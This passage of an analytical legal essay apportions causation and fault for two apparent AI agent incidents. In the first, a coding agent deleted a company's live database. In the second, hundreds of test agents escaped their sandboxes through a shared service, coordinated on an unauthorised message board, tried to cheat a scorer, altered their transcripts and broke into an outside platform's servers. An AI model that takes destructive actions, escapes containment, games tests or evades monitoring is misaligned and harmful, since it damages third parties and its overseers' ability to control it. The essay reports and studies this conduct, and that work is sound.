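This definition also includes causes that had nothing to do with the agent. Cooper told ABC News that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. If Railway had done so on Friday evening, the rental firms would have had their records the next morning. It is unclear why the restoration didn't happen sooner. Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and quoted Cooper's reply. But in the same post he complained that Cooper had not responded publicly,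 and he later praised him for stepping in "the moment he found out". A recent copy of the database outside Railway would also have helped, and PocketOS could have kept one.

### Four necessary conditions

A simple model treats the two-day loss as the result of four conditions that had to occur together.

| Condition | Who could have changed it | Likely result of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A broad token within the agent's reach | PocketOS, which stored it, and Railway, which designed it | Railway refuses the request |
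| The agent's decision to delete | Anthropic and Cursor, through the model and its instructions | The agent reports the mismatch and stops |
| No enforced approval | Cursor, and PocketOS if it had loosened the settings | A human refuses the command |
| Immediate deletion | Railway | PocketOS undoes the deletion the same day |

Halpern would write this as an equation. Let T, D, A and I stand for the token, the decision, the missing approval and the immediate deletion, with a value of 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. The loss L is then

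L = min(T, D, A, I)

Halpern uses the same form to model a forest so wet that a fire needs both lightning and a dropped match. On 24 April all four variables were 1, so L was 1. Changing any one to 0 makes L 0, so each condition passes the but-for test. All four are also causes under the NESS test, since together they are sufficient for the loss but no three of them are.

Some conditions in the model are more certain than others. A 48-hour delay would almost certainly have prevented the loss, because Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. An approval prompt might not have. The request contained the word `volumeDelete` and a string of letters and numbers, but nothing that identified the volume as PocketOS's live database. An engineer who believed the agent was working on the test system could easily have approved it. The condition "no enforced approval" must therefore mean that there was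 no check that would have stopped this deletion.

Such a check must also be one that the agent cannot answer itself, unlike Terraform's confirmation prompt. Crane complained that the API never asked for confirmation, and he specifically proposed a kind that an agent could not provide, such as a text message to a human.

### Equal shares

Causation is all or nothing, so several researchers have looked for a way to measure how much each cause contributed. Chockler and Halpern (2004), as summarised by Halpern, define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing that cause would prevent the outcome.

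Halpern uses an election as an example. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

As in the close election, the loss in the PocketOS deletion already depended on each of the four conditions, so k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1 for each. A degree of 1 means only that the condition had no substitute. The degrees are not percentages, and here they add up to 4.

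The Shapley value does produce shares that add up to the whole. The mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's gains when its members contribute differently. Applying it here means adding the four conditions one at a time in every possible order, and attributing the loss to whichever condition completes the set. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and each condition comes last in 6 of them, so each receives a quarter of the loss.

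Neither measure can rank the parties, because all four conditions have the same role in the equation. Swapping the labels "token" and "immediate deletion" would not change either result. The equation does not account for whether Crane could have known what the token allowed, or how much delaying deletion would have burdened Railway.

The Shapley value also depends on how one counts the conditions. If the model includes the slow recovery and the lack of a recent outside copy, there are six necessary conditions and each receives a sixth of the total. Railway controlled both the immediate deletion and the speed of recovery, so its share rises from at least a quarter to at least a third, even though its conduct is the same.

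The results can be perverse when one condition has a substitute. Suppose PocketOS had left two tokens in different files, either of which would have let the agent delete the volume. Each token now completes the set only if it comes fourth and the other comes last, which happens in 6 of the 120 possible orders. Each token therefore receives 1/20, and the remaining three conditions receive 3/10 each. Adding a second dangerous token has reduced the tokens' combined share from 25% to 10%. Chockler and Halpern's measure has a similar problem, because each token's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2.

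Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect their act to have, given what they know or should know. In Halpern's example, only one member of a ten-person firing squad has live bullets, and none of the ten knows which one. The shooter with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

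For PocketOS, suppose the other three conditions are in place. Storing the token then has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the token can delete volumes and 0 if it cannot. The customer's degree of blame would be 0.6 if they should have seen a 60% chance that the token could delete volumes, and 0.1 if they should have seen a 10% chance. Degree of blame is closer to how people judge carelessness, but it still ignores how hard it would have been to be careful.

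### How a jury would weigh the fault

Comparative fault lets a jury assign more fault to one party than another, even when the conduct of both was equally necessary to the harm. Under section 8 of the apportionment volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, how badly a party behaved depends partly on whether it was aware of the risk or indifferent to it. In a case such as PocketOS's, the parties would mostly argue about what each company knew, what a precaution would have cost and how far each had departed from normal practice.

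Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known statement about cost in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that each Railway customer faced a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of accidentally deleting a live volume through the API, at a cost of $50,000. Delayed deletion would then be worth $50 a year per customer. A company that omits a precaution costing $1 looks much worse than one that omits a $45 precaution, although both are careless under Hand's formula.

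Railway would have difficulty arguing that a safeguard was too difficult to add, because it had already built a 48-hour delay for deletions in its dashboard and extended it to the API within days of the incident. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that Amazon and Google both protect some of their database services against accidental deletion. Railway can answer that programs expect an API to carry out a valid command, and Abdelwahab notes that customers' automated scripts relied on this. That is a good reason not to require human confirmation for every request, but a weaker reason not to keep deleted data for two days, since most scripts would run exactly as before.

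PocketOS also omitted simple precautions. It left a working token in a file that the agent could read, and its newest recoverable backup was three months old. Engineers commonly follow the "3-2-1" rule, which calls for three copies of important data on two kinds of storage, with one copy kept elsewhere. Several commenters thought these omissions were the real failure, and one was shocked that Crane took practically no responsibility. Their criticism of the backups is fair, because a nightly copy would have protected PocketOS against many other accidents. Whether their criticism of the token is fair depends on what Railway told customers when they created one.

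Crane's post could also be used against PocketOS. He listed several earlier incidents in which Cursor's agents had destroyed files or ignored orders to stop, to show that Cursor had a poor record. If he already knew of them on 24 April, he knew that Cursor's safeguards could fail. If he found them while writing the post, they are mainly evidence of what Cursor should have known.

Cursor's share of the responsibility would depend mainly on why nobody approved the command. Its defence would be strong if PocketOS had chosen "Run Everything", a setting whose name is a fair warning, but weak if plan mode had failed, since Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a "critical bug" in enforcing that mode. Cursor's protections also had gaps that a customer might not expect. According to a reply in the forum thread *Critical incident*, apparently from Cursor's staff, the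 External-File Protection setting restricted the agent's file-editing tools but not deletion commands typed into a terminal.

Cursor later changed its defaults. According to its *run modes*, Cursor now uses a classifier, as Claude Code's auto mode does, to screen any call that the user has not approved in advance and that cannot run in the sandbox. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the company's documentation, recorded the new default in June. Cursor describes the classifier as a best-effort guardrail, not a hard security boundary. This description may help the company in future cases, because it makes it harder for customers to argue that they relied on the classifier completely.

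Anthropic's share is the hardest to assess. The model's decision was certainly a cause, but the company would be liable only if it had been careless in training, testing or releasing the model, or if a court found the model defective. Judging this would require knowing how often Opus 4.6 looks for unrelated credentials when a task goes wrong, and whether Anthropic knew. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* is a poor guide to fault. It lists AI as the main cause, but that classification is automatic, and it includes Railway's API among the systems involved without naming Railway as a responsible party.

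### What Railway already knew

The best evidence of what Railway knew comes from its own support forum. In *Postgress volume lost*, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), explains that two volumes were in conflict and that they tried to fix this by deleting one with the `volumeDelete` command. The customer deleted the wrong volume, which held their live data, on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion.

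A Railway employee answered that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently, as the API documentation stated. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the dashboard, and the API "bypasses this safeguard". The employee therefore knew about this gap before PocketOS's agent encountered it.

The forum shows only an approximate date for this reply. On 31 May, it listed both the customer's question and the reply as two months old. A reply written after 24 April would have been little more than five weeks old by then, so this one probably dates from mid-April. Railway could still dispute the timing, and its records would show the exact date.

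If the reply came first, it is strong evidence that Railway knew the API lacked the delay and that customers could therefore lose live data. Courts generally treat what employees learn at work as known to the company. Cooper told ABC News that the improvements under discussion were already "in active development" before the incident, which also suggests that Railway knew of the risk. Railway may have been addressing that risk responsibly, or it may have recognised the danger and left the endpoint open in the meantime. But eleven days is not long to redesign a deletion system, and one support thread does not prove that anyone senior had read it.

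Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved on 13 April, so Railway cannot easily argue that only an unpredictable AI would have exposed the problem. The day before PocketOS lost its database, Railway promoted a service that lets coding agents manage customers' projects. The agent did not use this service, so the service did not contribute to the loss, but Railway's promotion of it is evidence that the company expected agents among its users.

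The same thread also weakens part of PocketOS's case. Railway's documentation already included a warning that the command was permanent, and a customer who relied on Railway for all its recent backups could have read it. But the warning would have seemed irrelevant to someone who thought the token could only change web addresses.

### Two invented verdicts

The following example uses invented facts and percentages. In it, PocketOS has lost $50,000 and sues Railway and Cursor. Both versions include all four conditions, so they have the same causal model.

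| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's token screen | No description of what the token allowed | A clear label reading "full account access" |
| Railway's knowledge | Staff knew that customers had lost data through the API | No earlier reports |
| Cursor's settings | Plan mode, which failed because of a known bug | "Run Everything", chosen after a warning |
| PocketOS's outside backup | Three months old | Three months old |
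| Railway's share | 50% | 30% |
| Cursor's share | 30% | 5% |
| PocketOS's share | 20% | 65% |
| PocketOS recovers | $40,000 | $17,500 or nothing |

In version A, Railway has the largest share of responsibility because it knew about the danger and already had an easy remedy. Cursor also knew that a protection it advertised could fail. PocketOS's share comes from its old backup and from a token that it had no clear reason to think was dangerous.

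In version B, PocketOS twice ignored a plain warning, so it bears most of the fault. Railway keeps a substantial share because the delay would still have imposed little burden. How much PocketOS can recover depends on where it sues. In California, a claimant who is 65% at fault can still recover 35% of its damages. Most American states bar recovery by a claimant who is more than 50% at fault, and some also bar it at exactly 50%.

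Another jury could reasonably choose different numbers. If a rental firm sued instead, it would probably bear no share of the fault, and the jury would divide the whole loss among the companies.

### Contracts and the economic loss rule

A real claim by PocketOS might fail before a court apportioned fault. PocketOS was a customer of both Railway and Cursor, and online service contracts usually limit what a customer can claim. Such contracts often state that the service is provided "as is", exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous year. Many also make customers responsible for their own credentials and backups. If PocketOS had paid Railway $200 a month under a contract with such a cap, it could recover at most $2,400 of a $50,000 loss, however a jury judged Railway's conduct. A court would apply the terms in force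 on 24 April 2026, not a later version.

These limits are not absolute. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code prevents companies from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that an agreement generally cannot release a party from liability for future gross negligence, meaning an extreme departure from ordinary care. The support thread from 13 April could be important evidence of gross negligence, although failing to repair a documented weakness within eleven days is probably not an extreme departure from ordinary care.

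The economic loss rule is a separate obstacle. Under it, a person who carelessly causes someone else a purely financial loss, with no injury or property damage, usually owes nothing in tort. Courts worry that liability would otherwise have no obvious limit, since one accident can cost thousands of people money. When the two sides have a contract, courts also want them to rely on its terms instead of using a negligence claim to get around them.

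PocketOS might reply that its database was property and that the agent destroyed it. Courts have not treated data consistently. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company that lost its database had suffered no "direct physical loss", because the equipment storing the data was undamaged. The case concerned the wording of an insurance policy, so it does not settle the question in tort. The argument is also harder for PocketOS to make because it got its data back.

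The rental firms had no contract with Railway or Cursor, but the economic loss rule could bar their claims too. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles lost income after a gas leak drove thousands of residents from the area. The California Supreme Court refused to let them recover purely financial losses from the gas company. The court had made an exception in *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), where a contractor's slow renovation of an airport building caused a restaurant inside it to lose business. The contractor was working on the restaurant's premises and could see which business a delay would hurt.

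The rental firms would compare themselves to the restaurant, since they also depended on work that somebody else had ordered. But the exception is difficult to apply to Railway, which hosts software for many companies and may know nothing about their customers, while the contractor was dealing with one building and one known tenant.

A rental firm's most direct claim would be against PocketOS. If PocketOS had promised in its contract to keep the service running, the firm might not need to prove carelessness, and it would matter little whether an agent or an engineer had deleted the database. PocketOS could then owe its customers money that it was unable to recover from its own suppliers. It might bear nearly the whole loss even in version A, where the jury found it only 20% at fault.

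## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

PocketOS lost its database to a single request from one agent. Less than three months later, in July 2026, about 700 agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had built the models, set their task and run the test they escaped from, so it was both developer and operator, and fault does not have to be divided between two suppliers. The harder questions are whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, and how to describe causation when the attack did not depend on any single agent.

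### The attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters that stop its commercial products from attempting dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Instead, it relied on isolation, running each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet access. Most of the relevant agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and others ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells.

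The sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, which left a gap in their isolation. Agents discovered they could use the service to leave messages for one another, and then used flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Using these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

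*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best independent account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to fool the test's automated scorer and sought any records Hugging Face held of how it worked. Both accounts have the agents trying to pass the test, but OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as cheating by finding solutions online.

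Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose which dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. They left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the attacking agents had also altered parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI's earlier handling of warnings was mostly outside the investigation's scope, so the evidence on it comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

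### What people decided and what agents decided

Public argument about the attack quickly settled into a choice between two explanations that can both be true. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* describes them as either a machine escaping on its own, which is a new problem for the whole field, or an engineer misconfiguring a sandbox, which is one company's mistake. An agent can escape on its own through a gap that people left open. As KQED summarised the case, OpenAI told its models to hack but did not tell them to break into another company's servers.

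| Decision | Made by | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Using a test that contained impossible tasks | OpenAI's staff, unintentionally | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them |
| Removing the commercial safeguards | OpenAI's staff | In later experiments, the commercial harness and instructions could cut the tendency to attack forbidden systems to under 1% of its usual level |
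| Connecting the sandboxes to a shared service | OpenAI's staff | Agents used it both to communicate and to reach the internet |
| Resuming the tests on 7 July | OpenAI's staff | The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from tests launched after the restart |
| Looking for ways to cheat | Agents | An agent that failed its task honestly would have harmed nobody |
| Pooling discoveries | Agents | Together they reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have reached |
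| Attacking Hugging Face | Agents | More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time soon joined |

OpenAI's decisions influenced the agents' decisions. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded models for completing a task by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and this behaviour became more common as training went on. The research model had also trained during the weeks when an earlier message board and a route to the internet were open to it. An oversight in May may therefore have contributed to the attack both by leaving the environment weak and by teaching the model to exploit such weaknesses. Although no one at OpenAI chose to teach this, its staff designed the tasks and rewards.

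It is less certain that stopping the tests sooner would have prevented the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run could continue. If they had stopped it, they might have repaired the flaw they knew about and started again. They did almost exactly that a week later, and agents found another way out within days. The more useful counterfactual is one in which OpenAI kept the tests off until it had removed the shared service or rebuilt the isolation around it. OpenAI removed the service from its research sandboxes after the attack, so removal was possible, though doing it earlier might have delayed research.

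Hugging Face's flaws and its users' exposed credentials were probably but-for causes too. If Hugging Face sued for negligence, OpenAI could ask a jury to assign Hugging Face a share of the fault. That share would probably be small, since the weaknesses would have done no harm without an intruder, and KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. That delay cannot have caused the break-in, but monitoring failures before or during the attack could have.

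### When foreseeability is judged

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI has called the attack the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The two descriptions differ partly because foreseeability depends on the date at which one judges it and on how one describes the harm.

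Courts consider what a reasonable person would have foreseen when the defendant acted, not what people learned later. The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two patients paralysed in 1947 by a contaminated anaesthetic. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Doctors knew of this danger by the time of the trial, but Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". The court found that the hospital was not negligent because doctors had not known of the danger in 1947.

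OpenAI made several decisions, knowing more each time. According to its report, an agent tried to break out through the shared service on 8 May. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. A more serious alert than that of 27 June came on 5 July, when staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. Staff took it offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

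The decision to resume is much harder to defend than the original decision to run the tests, because on 7 July OpenAI had recent evidence that these agents would attack the service that connected their sandboxes, and that they could succeed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

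OpenAI has two reasonable answers. First, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the importance of the message board, because different teams had seen different parts of the problem. This helps to explain the mistake, but a court would probably treat what each team learned as known to the company, as it would with Railway's support staff. Second, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, and the agents got out through one that nobody had known about. This answer is stronger, since no operator can repair an unknown flaw. But an operator whose agents have just broken through one barrier has some reason to expect them to try the next, and can add a second barrier without knowing where the first is weak.

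The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. In a negligence case, either would be enough if a careful company would have noticed and acted. If OpenAI ignored signs that it understood, its conduct would look worse, and a claimant could more easily prove knowledge where a statute requires it.

### More than eighty losses of control

The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Their value as evidence of foreseeability depends on details that the state has not yet made public.

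One such detail is when each incident happened and when it was discovered. An agent's escape in August could not have served as a warning in July. An incident that took place in June but came to light in September is harder to judge. It gave no warning at the time, but the state could still use it if adequate monitoring would have revealed it then. OpenAI found many cases of misbehaviour only when it reviewed old records after the attack, which supports both its claim that it did not know of them and the state's claim that OpenAI was not watching closely enough.

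It is also unclear what "loss of control" means. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) notes that press coverage did not explain what the 80 incidents were. An agent that downloads a forbidden file has in some sense escaped its operator's control, but the download is only a weak warning of an attack on another company. If even five of the incidents before 7 July involved outside systems, those five would be a stronger warning than the other 75 together.

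### How broadly to describe the harm

Whether a court finds the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable depends largely on how specifically it describes the attack, because almost any accident is unforeseeable if described in enough detail. Nobody could have predicted that hundreds of agents would find each other through a software service and attack Hugging Face to learn how a scorer worked. But it was foreseeable that an agent trained and instructed to hack might well break into a computer outside the test.

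The leading case is *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding on a wharf ignited the oil and burned the wharf. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, accepted that nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. It held that a defendant is liable only for damage of a foreseeable kind. The wharf's owners lost because the fire was not foreseeable, although oil fouling the wharf was.

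The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire brought a separate case, *The Wagon Mound (No 2)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1966. They won because they had different evidence, which showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. A reasonable person would not have ignored even a small risk when stopping the spill was so easy. The wharf's owners could not safely have argued this, because if the engineer should have foreseen a fire, so should their own welders, and at the time their own carelessness could have defeated the claim.

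OpenAI's own report makes it difficult for the company to argue that the attack resembles the fire in the first case, a kind of damage that experts had thought impossible. The report lists uncontrolled outbound network activity and the use of prohibited destinations among the risks that OpenAI's network controls were meant to address. A company that builds a barrier against a kind of harm has foreseen it. OpenAI may have thought the risk small, but the second case shows that a small risk can be enough if the precaution is cheap. OpenAI could reply that rebuilding its test environment was much more expensive than closing a valve. This is a fair point about whether it was careless, but it doesn't make the harm unforeseeable.

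### Whether anyone must foresee the manner

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked or dropped a lamp into the hole. Paraffin vapour exploded, and the boy fell in and was badly burned. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury to a child playing with a lamp, even though the explosion was unforeseeable. The Colorado Supreme Court applied a similar rule to the stolen taxi.

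By this reasoning, the message board, the division of labour and the unknown software flaws belong to the manner of the attack. OpenAI did not have to foresee them if it should have foreseen that agents might escape and enter someone else's systems. By cooperating, the agents probably got further into those systems than one agent could have alone, but defendants are usually liable for the full extent of a foreseeable kind of harm.

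*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) offers OpenAI some support. A factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of very hot liquid. A minute or two later, an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The English Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable. A splash was foreseeable, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, even though both would cause burns. OpenAI could similarly argue that a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents is a different kind of event from one agent visiting a forbidden website.

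*Doughty* is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*, and the analogy to OpenAI is imperfect. No one in the factory had ever seen the cover react with the liquid, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchange messages and take over the shared service before the tests resumed. These British decisions also do not bind American courts. In *Ballard v. Uribe* (1986), the California Supreme Court divided the question of foreseeability between judge and jury. A judge deciding whether a duty exists considers whether the general category of conduct is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm suffered. The jury may then look more closely at what the particular defendant could have foreseen. OpenAI's argument about a rare combination of events would therefore be more useful before a jury.

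### An industry-wide challenge

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A defendant in a civil case cannot normally escape liability just because the state has not sued others who did the same thing, though the complaint about unequal treatment may be politically persuasive.

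The reply could be more useful as evidence of ordinary practice. If every careful developer tested models in much the same way, a jury might hesitate to call OpenAI careless. But industry custom is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available equipment.

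The same reply undermines any argument that the attack was unforeseeable. If every major laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI presumably had too. It admits in its report that it has spent about a decade studying "reward hacking", in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI can still argue that knowing models cheat is different from knowing they will attack other companies to do it. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar intrusions by their own models only in the weeks after the attack, so those disclosures cannot show what OpenAI should have expected in July.

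### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California has sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. Both require much less than proof that OpenAI's carelessness caused Hugging Face's losses. The state has not sued for negligence, and Hugging Face is not a party.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state must connect a practice to the company, but not to an injured victim. For example, if OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested models, the state could win on that claim even if the statements had nothing to do with the attack. It would have to show that the statements were likely to deceive members of the public. The attack would mainly be evidence that the statements were untrue.

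The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, so a court would have to decide what counts as one violation. If the whole attack were a single violation, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $5,000. If each of the 700 agents' participation were a separate violation, the two entities would owe $3.5 million. Misleading statements could lead to a far larger penalty, depending on how a court counts the people who received them.

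A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the community. Causation matters more here, but the harm is the continuing danger to the public, and the attack on Hugging Face is only one example of that danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld a finding that paint companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was hazardous. The court required the promotions to be a "substantial factor" in the problem, a looser test than but-for causation, and did not require proof of which advertisement led to which painted wall.

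California could similarly argue that OpenAI's testing is a substantial factor in a danger to everyone with a computer connected to the internet. The weakness of this argument is that a judge can only order a company to end a nuisance that still exists, and OpenAI has shut down the research model and rebuilt much of its test environment. This may be why the state emphasises the 80 other incidents and the risk of future ones.

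Some courts are also wary of applying public nuisance law to companies whose products cause widespread harm. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company had no control over its drugs after selling them. OpenAI could not easily use that argument, since its agents ran on its own computers.

### The nonprofit's suit

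Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small legal nonprofit, had sued OpenAI in San Francisco seven weeks earlier, on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. It wants a court order against further intrusions and has not asked for damages. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, had not.

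The words "causes to be accessed" suit the case well, because OpenAI's staff launched the agents that broke in but did not break into anything themselves. "Knowingly" is harder to prove. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but software is not an employee, so LASST will probably have to show what people knew. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. The events of 5 July support this with respect to OpenAI's own systems. It is for the court to decide whether knowing that agents have broken into your own systems amounts to knowingly causing them to enter someone else's. LASST also cites the new state law that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but that law does not establish what OpenAI knew.

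LASST, like the state, sued under the Unfair Competition Law, but a private claimant must show that it lost money or property "as a result of" the practice. LASST says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack. This argument follows *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can be injured when it has to spend staff time countering a threat to its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. The causes of LASST's alleged loss therefore include its own decision to respond, which OpenAI may describe as voluntary.

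OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". News reports up to mid-November mention no ruling in either case. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), and Alabama sent it a subpoena.

### Seven hundred agents and no necessary one

Suppose the attack needed at least 100 agents (an invented figure). If any one of the 700 had refused, the attack would still have succeeded with the other 699. Under the but-for test, then, no individual agent caused the attack, even though it could not have happened without them as a group. The test gives a similar result for each of the twenty-six mills that polluted the creek.

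The NESS test avoids this result. Any agent that took part can be grouped with 99 other participants. Together, the 100 agents are sufficient for the attack, but the other 99 alone are not, so every participant counts as a cause.

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, each agent has a degree of responsibility of only 1/601, because 600 others would have had to drop out before any remaining one became decisive. If exactly 100 agents had taken part, each would have had a degree of 1. Adding 600 unnecessary agents therefore reduces each one's responsibility to almost nothing, although Hugging Face is no better off. The measure is a sensible way to judge whether it was worth persuading one agent to stop. It would be absurd to use it to assess OpenAI, because OpenAI could then reduce the responsibility in its system by launching more agents.

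The real agents contributed different things to the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that found working credentials and later the first way into Hugging Face's servers. Another was the first to run its own code there and became an important coordinator, while a third gave out about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Removing one of these agents might have delayed the attack or changed its course. But others quickly reproduced several of the most important steps, and agents had set up a different message board five hours before the main one, so even the leaders may have been replaceable. The first agent to make a discovery would still be a cause, even if another was ready to make the same discovery later.

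It is also artificial to imagine one agent refusing while the others carry on. Many of the agents were copies of the same model in similar situations, and more than nine in ten of those active on the board joined the attack. Whatever would have made one agent refuse would probably have made most of them refuse. OpenAI controlled the training, the instructions and the shared service, and a change to any of these would have affected hundreds of agents at once.

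A court can treat the agents' acts together when it considers OpenAI's liability, because OpenAI launched every agent. The mills in *Warren v. Parkhurst* had different owners, and each could argue that the others would have polluted the creek anyway. If one company had owned all twenty-six, the court would not have needed to consider each mill separately. The right comparison for OpenAI is therefore with what would have happened without any of its wrongful conduct. If OpenAI had held off the tests until the isolation was sound, these agents would not have attacked. On that comparison, its conduct meets the ordinary but-for test.

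The number of agents would matter legally if they had belonged to different operators. Suppose one company had supplied 400 of the attackers and another 300. Either group would have been enough, so each company could argue that the attack would have happened without it. Under Section 27 of the *Restatement*, both would be causes. If twenty companies had supplied 35 agents each, no group would have been necessary or sufficient, and a court would need the NESS test or something like it.

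### What the next developer can foresee

OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Being the first known case may help to excuse what OpenAI failed to predict in July, but it will not help anyone whose agents do the same thing later. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI advises other organisations to assume that models may find unknown flaws, gain wider access and attack the controls around them. A developer that connects supposedly isolated agents to a shared service after that report has been warned of the kind of harm and one way it can happen.

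The warning applies whether or not a developer publishes its own incidents, because a reasonable company is expected to follow major events in its field. It may also lead juries to expect potential victims like Hugging Face to guard against large groups of agents, and juries may assign a larger share of the fault to firms that do not.

Publishing is still risky for a company. A claimant can quote its report, as both LASST and California have done with OpenAI's statements, and rules that protect later repairs do not necessarily protect a written admission that staff missed the signs. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge worrying that criticism might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. If developers respond by publishing less, others will have fewer warnings and a better excuse for failing to foresee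 the next attack, although that excuse became much weaker for tests like OpenAI's on 26 August 2026.

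## Anthropic's misconfigured security tests

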